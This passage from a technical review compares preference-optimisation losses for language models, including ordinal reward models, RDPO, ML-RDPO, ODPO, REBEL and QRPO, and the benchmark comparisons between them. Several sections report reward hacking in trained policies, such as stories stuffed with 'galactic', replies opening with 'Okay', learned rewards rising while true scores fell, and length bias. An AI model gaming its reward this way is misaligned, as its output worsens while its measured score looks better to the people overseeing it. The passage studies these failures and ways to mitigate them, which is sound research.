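Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured how wrong reward gaps can be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The model ranked 433 pairs in the wrong order, with an average gap of 3.8 and some gaps as large as 20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3.8 means 98% confidence in the wrong answer. A squared gap-matching loss would give such a pair far more influence than a near-tie.

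### Learning from graded comparisons

One remedy is to ask people how much better a response is. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the datasets that Afsharrad and colleagues used, grade each comparison on seven levels, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (much better). Developers already had three ways to use such grades in the reward-model loss:

| Method | Change to the Bradley-Terry loss | Example values, strongest preference first |
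|---|---|---|
| Margin | Subtract a margin from the reward gap | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | Multiply the loss by a weight | 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | Replace the single winner with a probability | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Someone has to choose these numbers by hand, and Afsharrad and colleagues object that they aren't based on a model of how people assign grades. They instead use ordinal regression, which learns thresholds between grades along with the rewards. For a reward gap s, the probability of a grade at or below a given level is σ(ζ − s), where ζ is the threshold above that level. For example, with positive thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a reward gap of 2 gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "better", 20% of "slightly better" and 18% of any lower grade.

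Grades partly address Whitfill and Slocum's objection. People would presumably grade a dangerous medical error as a larger difference than a spelling mistake, but all differences above the top threshold get the same grade.

Grades do not determine the overall scale of the rewards, however. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training example between the right thresholds, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on the squared thresholds to stop the scale from growing. The relative spacing of the grades then comes from the data, while the overall scale depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

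With symmetric thresholds, the ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench instead of 433, and the average size of an error fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The error count is safer evidence than the average size, which may have fallen partly because the penalty shrinks all the model's gaps, including the correct ones. The same model had a higher overall score than all three hand-tuned methods in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, starting model and benchmark.

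Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the gaps in the hand-tuned models needed only rescaling. They froze those models, fitted thresholds to their reward gaps, and predicted the grades of 448 new comparisons. The best frozen model came within one level 48.7% of the time, against 72.5% for the ordinal model. Thresholds can correct any stretching or squeezing of the scale that keeps the gaps in the same order, so this suggests that the frozen models often gave larger gaps to weaker preferences. But the fitting may have been poor, because two of the three frozen models predicted the exact grade less than 13% of the time, while always guessing the most common of the seven grades would be right at least 14% of the time.

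Comparisons between responses, even graded ones, don't determine the absolute level of reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets this level using labels that mark individual responses as good, normal or bad. Its reward model assigns each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and the labels indicate which part of the scale the response belongs in. The labels raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points, excluding RewardBench, which the paper describes as contaminated. These benchmarks mostly test whether responses are ranked correctly, so they may miss much of the benefit of knowing the level. Within each part of the scale, however, training still pushes preferred responses towards the top and rejected ones towards the bottom, which exaggerates small differences between them.

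### When the policy finds the errors

A reward model's errors matter more once a policy trains against them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model online for clinical counselling and for creative writing, with a Bradley-Terry reward model for each. They used a form of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so larger reward gaps produced larger updates.

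The reward scores rose throughout training, but the counselling model's score on an outside benchmark reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step, and the writing model's fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without improving its responses. It can also affect methods that use only rankings. A reward model that scores "galactic" stories higher also ranks them higher, so DPO with labels from that model would learn the same bias. Reward magnitudes can worsen the problem by giving the most overrated responses the largest targets. Offline training limits it because the policy cannot search for new text that the reward model overrates, but REBEL and the online forms of RPO allow this search.

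Baldo and colleagues correct the scores during training. Every five steps, another language model searches a sample of responses for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge model then checks every new response and subtracts 0.5 from its reward for each listed habit. With these deductions, the two policies finished at 3.80 and 60.5 on the outside benchmarks, despite lower scores from the reward models. Retraining the reward model on the listed habits did not prevent reward hacking.

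### Compressing high rewards

Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic loss guards against reward errors by using several reward models. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep one reward model but shrink the differences between its highest scores, where they think differences matter least and are least reliable.

Their argument starts from what the policy should produce. Call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response for the same prompt. A reasonable aim is to make each response more likely in proportion to its chance of being good:

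π_target(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

The best policy for the RLHF objective with a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). The two match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gives

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of the reference response.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw rewards differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 the best policy multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by only 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion with the raw reward and 1.09 with the transformed one. Few readers would notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model may well rank them in the wrong order.

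Far below the reference, the transformation hardly changes the gaps. A gap of 5 shrinks to 4.3 if it lies just below the reference and to 0.7 if it lies just above. A dangerous answer can therefore keep its large penalty while two excellent answers become nearly equal. This is an advantage over the KL distance in RPO, which flattens every large gap regardless of where it lies. However, adding a constant to all the raw rewards for a prompt would change the transformed gaps, so the developer must now know the reward level to set a sensible r_ref(x) for every prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards. For harmlessness, they used the reward of a stock refusal.

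Transformed rewards are also easier to combine. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the sum of the transformed rewards favours the first by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, because its chance of beating both references is 81% and the other's is about 45%, if the two judgements are independent.

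Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data at several values of β. Transformed rewards gave more improvement than raw rewards for the same KL divergence. When the policy moved far from the reference policy, the results with raw rewards deteriorated, as one would expect from reward hacking. One of the two evaluators was a larger reward model trained on the same preference dataset, so it may share some errors with the reward model used in training, but the other was a general language model. A gap-matching loss could use u in place of r without any other change.

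### RDPO: ratings as a margin

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose to use ratings and preference labels together, with a parameter for how far to trust the ratings. Their first method, Ratings DPO (RDPO), adds the rating r̂ to the unknown reward r behind the labels:

maximise the average of r(x, y) + (β/β1) · r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

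The smaller β1 is, the more the ratings count. The best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β + r̂(x, y)/β1) / Z(x),

and solving for the unknown reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − (β/β1) · r̂(x, y) + β log Z(x).

The remaining steps are the same as in DPO's derivation. With d for the gap between the implicit rewards and g for the gap between the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses, the result is

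L_RDPO = −log σ(d − (β/β1) · g).

RDPO uses the scaled rating gap as a margin, so its push on a pair falls below half strength only when d exceeds that margin, whereas DPO's does so as soon as d is above zero. If β1 equals β and both implicit rewards start at zero, RDPO's initial push is 0.51 for a rating gap of 0.05 and 0.69 for a gap of 0.8. Above the margin the push keeps weakening but never reverses, so with hard labels the loss still sets no finite target for the implicit gap.

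RDPO nevertheless keeps information that hard-label DPO loses. If ordinary gradient descent runs for long enough on two isolated pairs, both implicit reward gaps keep growing, but the difference between them approaches the difference between the pairs' margins. For rating gaps of 0.8 and 0.05, that difference approaches 0.75 under RDPO and zero under DPO.

With many verdicts on each pair, the loss has a finite minimum at the true reward gap plus the margin. Accurate ratings therefore count the same reward twice. When β and β1 are both 0.1, the implicit gap is twice the true gap, and the best policy is the one that ordinary RLHF would produce at β = 0.05. In general, RDPO acts like RLHF with a penalty of

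β′ = β·β1 / (β + β1),

which is always smaller than β. This means that a comparison of RDPO and DPO at the same β has the same flaw as the comparison of VCB and DPO, since RDPO aims for a policy further from the reference.

A variant, Ratings IPO (RIPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L_RIPO = (d − (β/β1) · g − ½)².

This is the Distilled DPO loss with scaled ratings and an extra ½ in the target. The extra ½ makes the targets inconsistent, as they are in IPO. If β1 equals β and y1, y2 and y3 have rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9, the target for y3 over y1 is 1.3, but the targets for y2 over y1 and y3 over y2 add up to 1.8.

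### ML-RDPO: ratings as noisy measurements

The second method, maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO), treats the preference label and the rating gap as two separate measurements of the same true gap. The label follows the Bradley-Terry model. The rating gap is the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V. If the two are independent once the responses are known, the log-likelihood of both is the sum of their log-likelihoods. Putting the implicit gap d in place of the true gap gives

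L_ML-RDPO = −log σ(d) + (g − d)² / (2V).

The first term is the DPO loss. The second is the Distilled DPO loss, and its weight rises as V falls. V thus plays much the same role as β1, and a small V means high trust in the ratings.

Unlike RDPO, ML-RDPO gives each pair a finite target even with a hard label. At the target, the implicit gap d equals g + V · σ(−d), where g is the rating gap, so the label can widen the gap by no more than V. The best value of V in Viano and colleagues' search was 1/100. At that setting, a rating gap of 0.8 gives an implicit gap of 0.803, so ML-RDPO is almost the same as Distilled DPO. The setting is also implausible as a description of the data, because it implies that two thirds of the rating gaps are within 0.1 of the truth. In practice, V seems to work as a weight rather than as an estimate of noise.

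Neither method uses the reward level. Viano and colleagues begin by criticising preference labels because they cannot distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones, but they leave the use of individual ratings to future work.

### What the bounds promise

The theory concerns how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy, with the KL penalty included. Let N be the number of preference pairs, R the largest possible reward, and C a measure of how poorly the data cover the responses that a policy might produce. For DPO, the shortfall is at most of the order of

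√(C · E_DPO), where E_DPO is proportional to R² · e^(4R) / N.

The exponential has a simple source. If one response is better than another by R, the worse one wins only about once in e^R comparisons. With R = 10, a developer would need some 22,000 verdicts on a pair to expect a single contrary one, and without contrary verdicts the labels look the same for a gap of 10 as for a gap of 20. A rating measures the gap directly. For RDPO the bound becomes

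√(C · min(E_DPO, E_rating)),

where E_rating is the average squared error of the rating gaps on pairs like those in the data. It holds when β1 = β · E_rating / E_DPO. If the ratings' error is a quarter of DPO's, for example, β1 should be a quarter of β. If the ratings are useless, β1 should be so large that RDPO turns into DPO, and that is the sense in which a well-chosen β1 makes RDPO no worse than DPO. For ML-RDPO, the bound is of the order of

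√(C · min(R² · e^(4R), R² + V) / N),

leaving out a logarithm. (The published theorem has e^R, but its proof gives e^(4R).) The second option grows only polynomially with R. At R = 10 and V = 1/100, the two options are about 2 × 10^19 and 100. These are upper limits on the error, so DPO may do much better than its limit suggests. Viano and colleagues note that online methods can reduce the effect of the exponential, and that earlier work conjectures it to be unavoidable offline.

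The bounds rest on several assumptions:

- Both responses in each pair come independently from the same policy.
- The preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and rewards lie in a limited range.
- The model can represent the best policy for every reward function in that range.
- Training finds the minimum of the loss among policies whose implicit gaps stay within set limits.
- For ML-RDPO only, the errors in the rating gaps are normal, average zero, and are independent of the labels.

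ML-RDPO's last assumption is the most relevant to the objection to reward magnitudes. Errors that average zero cancel out over many pairs, but a reward model that favours long answers or "Okay" repeats the same error. RDPO's theorem allows for such bias by counting it in E_rating. E_DPO shrinks as N grows but E_rating doesn't, so with enough preference data, biased ratings stop improving the bound. The theorem also measures the shortfall at the smaller penalty β′, and it requires β1 to be set from two errors whose sizes no developer knows.

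### Tests with accurate, corrupted and missing ratings

Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the models' responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate for all three models on Arena-Hard and came second or third for each on AlpacaEval, where ML-RDPO came first with Mistral and Zephyr, and RPO with Llama. The other methods tested were DPO, IPO, Distilled DPO, MaPPO and SimPO, a form of DPO with no reference policy.

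The search for β1 and V used Zephyr and AlpacaEval, with β at 0.1:

| RDPO: β1 | Win rate | ML-RDPO: V | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

The starting model scored 15.1%. The caption names the starting model as the opponent, but a model should score about 50% against itself, so the opponent was presumably GPT-4. RDPO with β1 = 1, which is close to DPO because its margin is only a tenth of the rating gap, made the model worse than it was before training. This casts doubt on the DPO baseline, which used the same β and learning rate. Viano and colleagues also chose β1 and V using results on one of the two test benchmarks, though the values worked well for the other two models. They also write RPO's loss with the policy's and the ratings' probabilities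 swapped relative to NVIDIA's version. If they trained with that loss, their RPO baseline was a different method from NVIDIA's.

One robustness test swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs and left the preference labels unchanged. With Llama, RDPO's win rate fell quickly as the share of swaps rose at β1 = 1/40, but hardly changed at β1 = 1/10. This is probably because swapping a rating gap of 2 turns the margin negative, which cuts the pair's initial gradient weight from 0.88 to 0.12 at β1 = 1/10. At β1 = 1/40, the weight falls from nearly 1 to 0.0003, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. When random normal noise was added to the ratings instead, the two settings performed about equally at low noise, and β1 = 1/10 again did better at high noise.

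These are mild tests of the main objection because the labels stayed correct and the errors were random, while a reward model's errors are often systematic. When a reward model supplies both the labels and the ratings, overrating a response distorts both. UltraFeedback has this weakness because its preference labels and rating gaps come from the same GPT-4 ratings, so the labels and ratings are not the independent sources that ML-RDPO's theory assumes.

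In another experiment, ML-RDPO did better than DPO even though half of Mistral's training pairs had no ratings. ML-RDPO can leave out the squared term for an unrated pair. RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair, so a developer would first have to train a model to fill in the missing ratings.

The best β1 for SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, was 0.005, one-twentieth of the best value for Zephyr. The ratings were no more accurate for the smaller model, so β1 cannot reflect only trust in the ratings. It also sets how far the policy moves, as the formula for β′ implies. Viano and colleagues say that their theory does not explain the effect of model size.

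### Margins, weights and filters

RDPO's loss is a special case of an earlier one, ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. ODPO subtracts an offset α · f(g) from the implicit gap inside the sigmoid, where f is any increasing function. The two losses are identical when f(g) = g and α = β/β1. Amini and colleagues derived ODPO from the probability that the preferred response is better by at least the offset, assuming each implicit reward carries the kind of random noise that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Viano and colleagues added the bounds and the link to the RLHF objective.

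ODPO's tests also avoid the problem of comparing methods at the same β. In one, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and plotted each run's reward against its KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, every run that no other run beat on both measures used ODPO. With 7,500 pairs, two thirds of such runs did. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, ODPO's share was 100% with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. This is better evidence for margins than a win rate at one setting, but the classifier that produced the sentiment scores also defined the reward, so the scores and the margins based on them had no errors.

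According to Viano and colleagues, *MaPPO*, one of the baselines above, multiplies β by the rating gap for the rejected response only. It therefore pushes down a response that lost by 0.05 a twentieth as strongly as it pushes up the winner, which protects good responses that narrowly lost. However, the partition function no longer cancels, so DPO's derivation does not justify the loss. *MaPPO* (2025) justifies it as a way to add prior knowledge to DPO, and reports steady improvements for models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

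A simpler method is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the reward gap. The table compares this with the other losses for two isolated pairs with hard labels and reward gaps of 0.05 and 0.8. The comparison uses β1 = β, V = 1/100 and a weight equal to the reward gap.

| Loss | Initial push, gap 0.05 | Initial push, gap 0.8 | Implicit gaps after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
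| DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unlimited, equal |
| Weighted DPO | 0.025 | 0.4 | Unlimited, 2.8 apart |
| ODPO, RDPO | 0.51 | 0.69 | Unlimited, 0.75 apart |
| RIPO | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.55 and 1.30 |
| ML-RDPO | 5.5 | 80 | 0.055 and 0.803 |

A weight has less lasting effect than a margin when raters disagree. If 69% of verdicts favour one response, the weighted loss for an isolated pair is lowest at a gap of 0.8, whatever the weight. The weight then matters only if training stops early or if pairs compete for the same parameters. Pairs do compete in a language model, so the weight affects which ones training fits first.

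Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, tested reward-based weights on problems where rewards are exact. In one example, a model chooses which places to visit on a limited budget, and a program can calculate the value of each route. Their loss weights the better route by 1 plus a multiple of the reward gap divided by the batch's average gap. It also gives the opposite preference a weight of 1, which makes it a soft-label loss with a finite target. Their method consistently outperformed the unweighted version. This supports using reward gaps when they contain no errors, but provides little evidence about language models with learned rewards.

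Other methods try to judge how reliable each comparison is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combines a margin based on the strength of the preference with a learned scale for each prompt. One version divides the implicit gap by the scale and then subtracts the margin, so an uncertain prompt needs a larger implicit gap to meet the same margin. The other subtracts the margin first and then divides, which leaves the required gap unchanged and weakens the training signal from uncertain prompts. The second version is the more natural way to allow for error, and the paper's length-normalised method builds on it.

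In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each comparison while the policy trains. Comparisons that agree with the policy keep a weight of 1, while those that contradict it can receive less. They prove that finding every reversed label from one verdict per pair requires reward gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Reversed labels on pairs with nearly equal rewards therefore cannot be identified reliably, though they also do the least harm.

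Filtering pairs by reward gap depends least on accurate reward values, because it only has to separate large gaps from small ones. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trained on pairs whose scores from a grading rubric differed by at least a set margin. Raising the margin from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and increased the share of preferred responses written by a stronger teacher model. The paper used the DPO loss on the remaining pairs, so a gap of five initially gets no more weight than a gap of one.

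## Comparisons with DPO under equal conditions

Most of the results so far come from people who tested a method they had invented and trained the rival methods themselves. This tends to favour the new method even when everyone acts in good faith, because its inventors know which settings suit it. Mao and colleagues, for example, searched for VCB's best β but report no such search for DPO. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the inventors of SimPO, a form of DPO with no reference policy, tried four times as many settings for SimPO as for DPO.

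Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained DPO models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings and found that performance depends strongly on the learning rate and β. The settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks, so validation loss is not a reliable guide for tuning. *ξ-DPO* reports a 12% relative improvement in win rate over a rival method, AlphaDPO, on one Mistral model, but this gain may come from the tuning as well as from the new loss function.

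Differences in evaluation make it even harder to compare results between papers. AlpacaEval does not specify how to sample a model's responses. Matrenok and colleagues found that one team had tested a Llama 3 model with greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, while another had searched for the best sampling temperature and reported results at 0.9.

Two studies from 2025 avoid most of these problems by giving every method the same starting models and almost the same data and rewards. Neither study is neutral, because Sun and colleagues were developing RPO and Matrenok's team had invented QRPO. But both report unfavourable results for methods based on reward gaps.

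### Offline training with a known judge

Sun and colleagues used NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, generated several responses from each to 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and scored the responses with the reward model. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random response as rejected. After training, they used the same reward model to compare each model's responses with those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

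They chose this design because ordinary benchmarks were too noisy. In a trial run, the judge's scores rose clearly during training, while results on MT-Bench fluctuated so much that they hardly showed any effect of the training prompts.

The table gives win rates for offline training with two responses per prompt. "Chat" stands for 1,024 unseen prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and "Alpaca" for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

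| Method | Information used | 8B, chat | 8B, Alpaca | 70B, chat | 70B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Order | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | Order | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| KTO | Good or bad label | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| RPO, KL distance | Order, gap, scale across prompts | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared error | Order, gap, scale across prompts | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

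The KL version of RPO roughly tied with DPO on the smaller model and was slightly behind on the larger one. The squared version lost to DPO by 7 to 10 points everywhere. The smaller model's results are averages of three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of at most 2 points for these three methods, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The larger model's results come from single runs.

The squared loss also did worse than DPO on the judge's average score. Its gain over the starting model was 75% of DPO's at 8 billion parameters and 72% at 70 billion. Win rate alone might undervalue a gap-matching loss, because it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, while the loss gives more weight to large improvements. The average score counts those improvements in full.

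Even the KL version's near-tie with DPO is weak support for using reward gaps. Sun and colleagues searched values of η, which scales the reward gap, from 1 to 100. At η = 100, a gap of only 0.1 becomes a target of 10, where the KL loss is practically the same as the DPO loss. The KL version could therefore have matched DPO by using nearly the same loss, and even with this tuning it was not clearly better.

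DPO also benefited from the reward scores in this experiment, through the choice of pairs rather than through its loss. The preferred response was the best of several, so it was usually better than the model's typical response. This gave DPO some information about the reward level that it would not have had from two random responses.

Of the methods in these tests, the squared loss is the closest to VCB. Both fit the implicit reward gap to a reward model's gap by squared error, but VCB also divides each gap by the standard deviation for the prompt, combines pairs with a log-sum-exp and uses 8 or 16 responses per prompt. More responses alone would probably not have brought the squared loss level with DPO. With four responses per prompt instead of two, its win rate on chat prompts fell to 60.1% for the smaller model and rose to 76.1% for the larger, both well below DPO's win rates with two.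 The effects of the division and the log-sum-exp remain untested.

### Fresh responses, further rounds and learned rewards

Online training raised RPO's win rates with both distances. On chat prompts, online RPO with the KL distance led offline DPO by 8 points with the smaller model and 4 with the larger. But Sun and colleagues report no online DPO run, so this lead may have come entirely from training on fresh responses.

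Repeating offline training is another way to get fresher data. In each round, the latest model becomes the reference policy and generates new responses, which the judge scores.

| Win rate on chat prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, offline DPO | 68.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| 70B, offline RPO, KL distance | 75.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| 70B, online RPO, KL distance | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

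Two more rounds of plain DPO added 15 points, far more than any change of loss did. They took the smaller model past the 78.6% that one round of online RPO achieved. With the larger model, offline RPO caught up with online RPO on these prompts by the third round, although online training stayed ahead on AlpacaEval, 93.8% to 92.2%.

All these runs had direct access to the judge's labels or scores. With human raters, a developer who wants reward values must first train a reward model on the comparisons, as Mao and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues imitated this by training a Bradley-Terry reward model on the smaller model's preference pairs, then training the policy online on its scores. Both versions of RPO reached only 57.3%, whereas offline DPO, trained directly on the same pairs, had reached 70.5%. The online runs showed reward hacking, as the learned reward kept rising during training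 while the true judge's scores fell.

This is a serious result for value-based methods, because DPO made much better use of the same comparisons. It doesn't directly test VCB, which trains offline and so gives the policy less opportunity to exploit its reward model. An offline run with the learned scores would have been more informative about VCB, but Sun and colleagues did not report one.

### DPO, SimPO, REBEL and QRPO with equal budgets

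Matrenok and colleagues compared four losses, training 225 models with each. Of these, 216 cover every combination of two models (Llama 8B and Mistral 7B), two chat datasets, six ways of preparing the data, three learning rates and three values of β. The other nine were trained on a programming task. The six ways of preparing the data differ in whether the model is first fine-tuned on the preferred responses and in which pairs it then trains on: the dataset's own responses, the best and worst of six new responses from the starting model, or new responses from that model paired at random.

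The reward model ArmoRM supplied rewards for REBEL and QRPO and nearly all the preference labels for DPO and SimPO. REBEL ran for a single round with a fixed reference policy, so its loss is the squared gap-matching loss. For each method, the researchers chose the model with the highest reward on validation prompts before running AlpacaEval 2. The first four rows of the table give length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and the last row gives the average share of tests that the model's programs passed.

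| Starting model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama, LeetCode problems | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO came first or tied for first every time. But with Mistral, it tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback and led SimPO by only 0.4 points on Magpie-Air, where DPO's model had a slightly higher ArmoRM reward than QRPO's. SimPO, which uses only the order of the rewards, stayed within 3 points of QRPO in all four chat tests. Each model comes from one training run, so leads of a point or two may not hold if the training is repeated.

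QRPO's 10-point lead over DPO with Llama on UltraFeedback is much larger, but conditions were also least equal there. QRPO's best model was trained on the dataset's own responses with ArmoRM's rewards. For those responses, DPO used only the dataset's preference labels, which came from GPT-4. DPO's best model was trained on new responses that ArmoRM had labelled, so the two best models differed in their data as well as their loss.

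Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the reward gaps, but it beat DPO in only one row of five, by 0.1 points. In the LeetCode row, the rewards came from running each program on up to 100 tests, so no reward model could have distorted the gaps. DPO also makes no distinction between a pair of programs that pass 20% and 10% of the tests and a pair that pass all and none. The task should therefore have suited REBEL, but it finished 4 points behind DPO. The test set had only about 114 problems, and the reported error margins of 1 to 2 points cover repeated sampling of answers, not the choice of problems, so both this difference and QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO are uncertain.

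Each method was tried with the same number of settings, but this did not give them quite equal chances. On the chat tasks, DPO's three values of β were 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, while REBEL's were 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01, following an earlier study. ArmoRM's scores are small, and training typically raised the average by a few hundredths. For a reward gap of 0.04, REBEL's three values give target log-ratio differences of 40,000, 400 and 4. A β between 0.0001 and 0.01 might have worked better. QRPO had a small advantage because its range came from preliminary experiments on another chat dataset.

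The choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss. With Llama on Magpie-Air, the reward differed between the best and worst ways of preparing the data by 0.016 for REBEL and 0.018 for QRPO, while the best models from all four methods were within 0.004 of one another. Wider reward gaps between the paired responses didn't always help. With the same model and prompts, DPO reached a higher reward when trained on random pairs of new responses than on the best and worst of six.

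### Length bias

Matrenok and colleagues also checked whether the trained models' implicit rewards favour longer responses. They measured how much longer or shorter each response was than the starting model's usual responses to the same prompt, and plotted this against the response's implicit reward. For the Llama model trained with DPO on Magpie-Air, longer responses had higher implicit rewards. SimPO made responses shorter overall, but the trend was just as strong. REBEL and QRPO showed no such trend.

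They suggest that the labels explain the difference. ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract length bias, but turning its scores into winners and losers may bring the bias back. Suppose that half the pairs have a reward gap of only 0.01 and the longer response wins 80% of them, while the other half have a gap of 0.1 and the longer response wins half of them. The longer response then wins 65% of all pairs, and DPO, which at first weights every pair equally, can learn to favour longer responses. Weighting each pair in proportion to its gap lowers the figure to 53%.

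This would explain REBEL's result better than QRPO's. On Magpie-Air, QRPO's quantile rewards were all 0 or 1, so they were no finer than DPO's labels. The QRPO model may have avoided the trend for another reason, perhaps because QRPO scored each response relative to the starting model's usual level.

The AlpacaEval results also suggest that QRPO does not always avoid length bias. On UltraFeedback, QRPO's Llama model had a raw win rate of 65.6%, which dropped to 49.8% after the correction for length, while DPO's rose from 34.3% to 39.4%. Such a large drop usually means that a model wins partly by writing more. The correction removes much of that advantage, but GPT-4 Turbo's other biases still affect the score. This problem is worse for Sun and colleagues because their judge also provided the training signal, so a policy that had learned the judge's quirks would get full credit for them.

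### Why squared gap regression may lag behind

Errors in the reward model can't explain why the squared loss lost to DPO in these experiments. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, the judge's scores were correct by definition, and on LeetCode the scores came from tests.

The finite target could be the cause, if training stops widening a gap when widening it further would have helped. This seems unlikely for REBEL's chat models, because those that Matrenok and colleagues selected on Magpie-Air, and with Llama on UltraFeedback, had a β of 0.0001 or less. At such values, training cannot get close to the targets.

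A more plausible hypothesis is that the squared loss gives too much weight to a few pairs. When the model can't reach the targets, each pair influences it in proportion to the pair's reward gap, so pairs with nearly equal rewards contribute little. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution and each pair is equally noisy, a gap-weighted average over 120,000 pairs is about as noisy as a plain average over 60,000. The KL distance limits the influence of large gaps, and it did about as well as DPO. QRPO, whose quantile rewards are also bounded, did better than REBEL.

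If this is right, VCB's division by the standard deviation might help, because it stops prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating. Sun and colleagues note that the KL loss has a similar effect when it compares several responses at once, because it converts their rewards into shares that add up to one. They liken this to GRPO's normalisation. VCB's log-sum-exp might work against the division, since it concentrates the weight on the largest errors within each prompt. Adding each of these two features separately to the squared loss would show whether it helps, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

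Poor tuning is the least interesting explanation, but it can't be ruled out. Sun and colleagues used one learning rate for all their offline RPO runs, and the values of β in REBEL were far apart.

### Two broader benchmarks

Neither study shows whether reward magnitudes help when DPO also trains online. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It compares 17 algorithms on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH in more than 3,500 training runs, starting from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Every algorithm got the same budget, with three values for each of three settings, and DPO collected new preferences during training.

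DPO and IPO finished in the leading group, along with GRPO, best-of-N training and REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement-learning method behind RLOO. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, as VCB does, and REINFORCE uses the raw rewards. So when all the methods trained on fresh responses, those that used the size of the rewards had no clear advantage over those that used only their order. DRO, which learns from the reward of a single response, had promising reward curves but did not make the leading group. The benchmark did not include VCB, RPO, REBEL or QRPO.

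Its final ranking is fairly coarse. A larger Gemma model judged responses to 200 prompts per algorithm, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If the judge's errors favour neither side, a true win rate of 80% would appear as 62%. If the two tests were also independent, two algorithms' true win rates would have to differ by about 25 points for the observed difference to be statistically significant.

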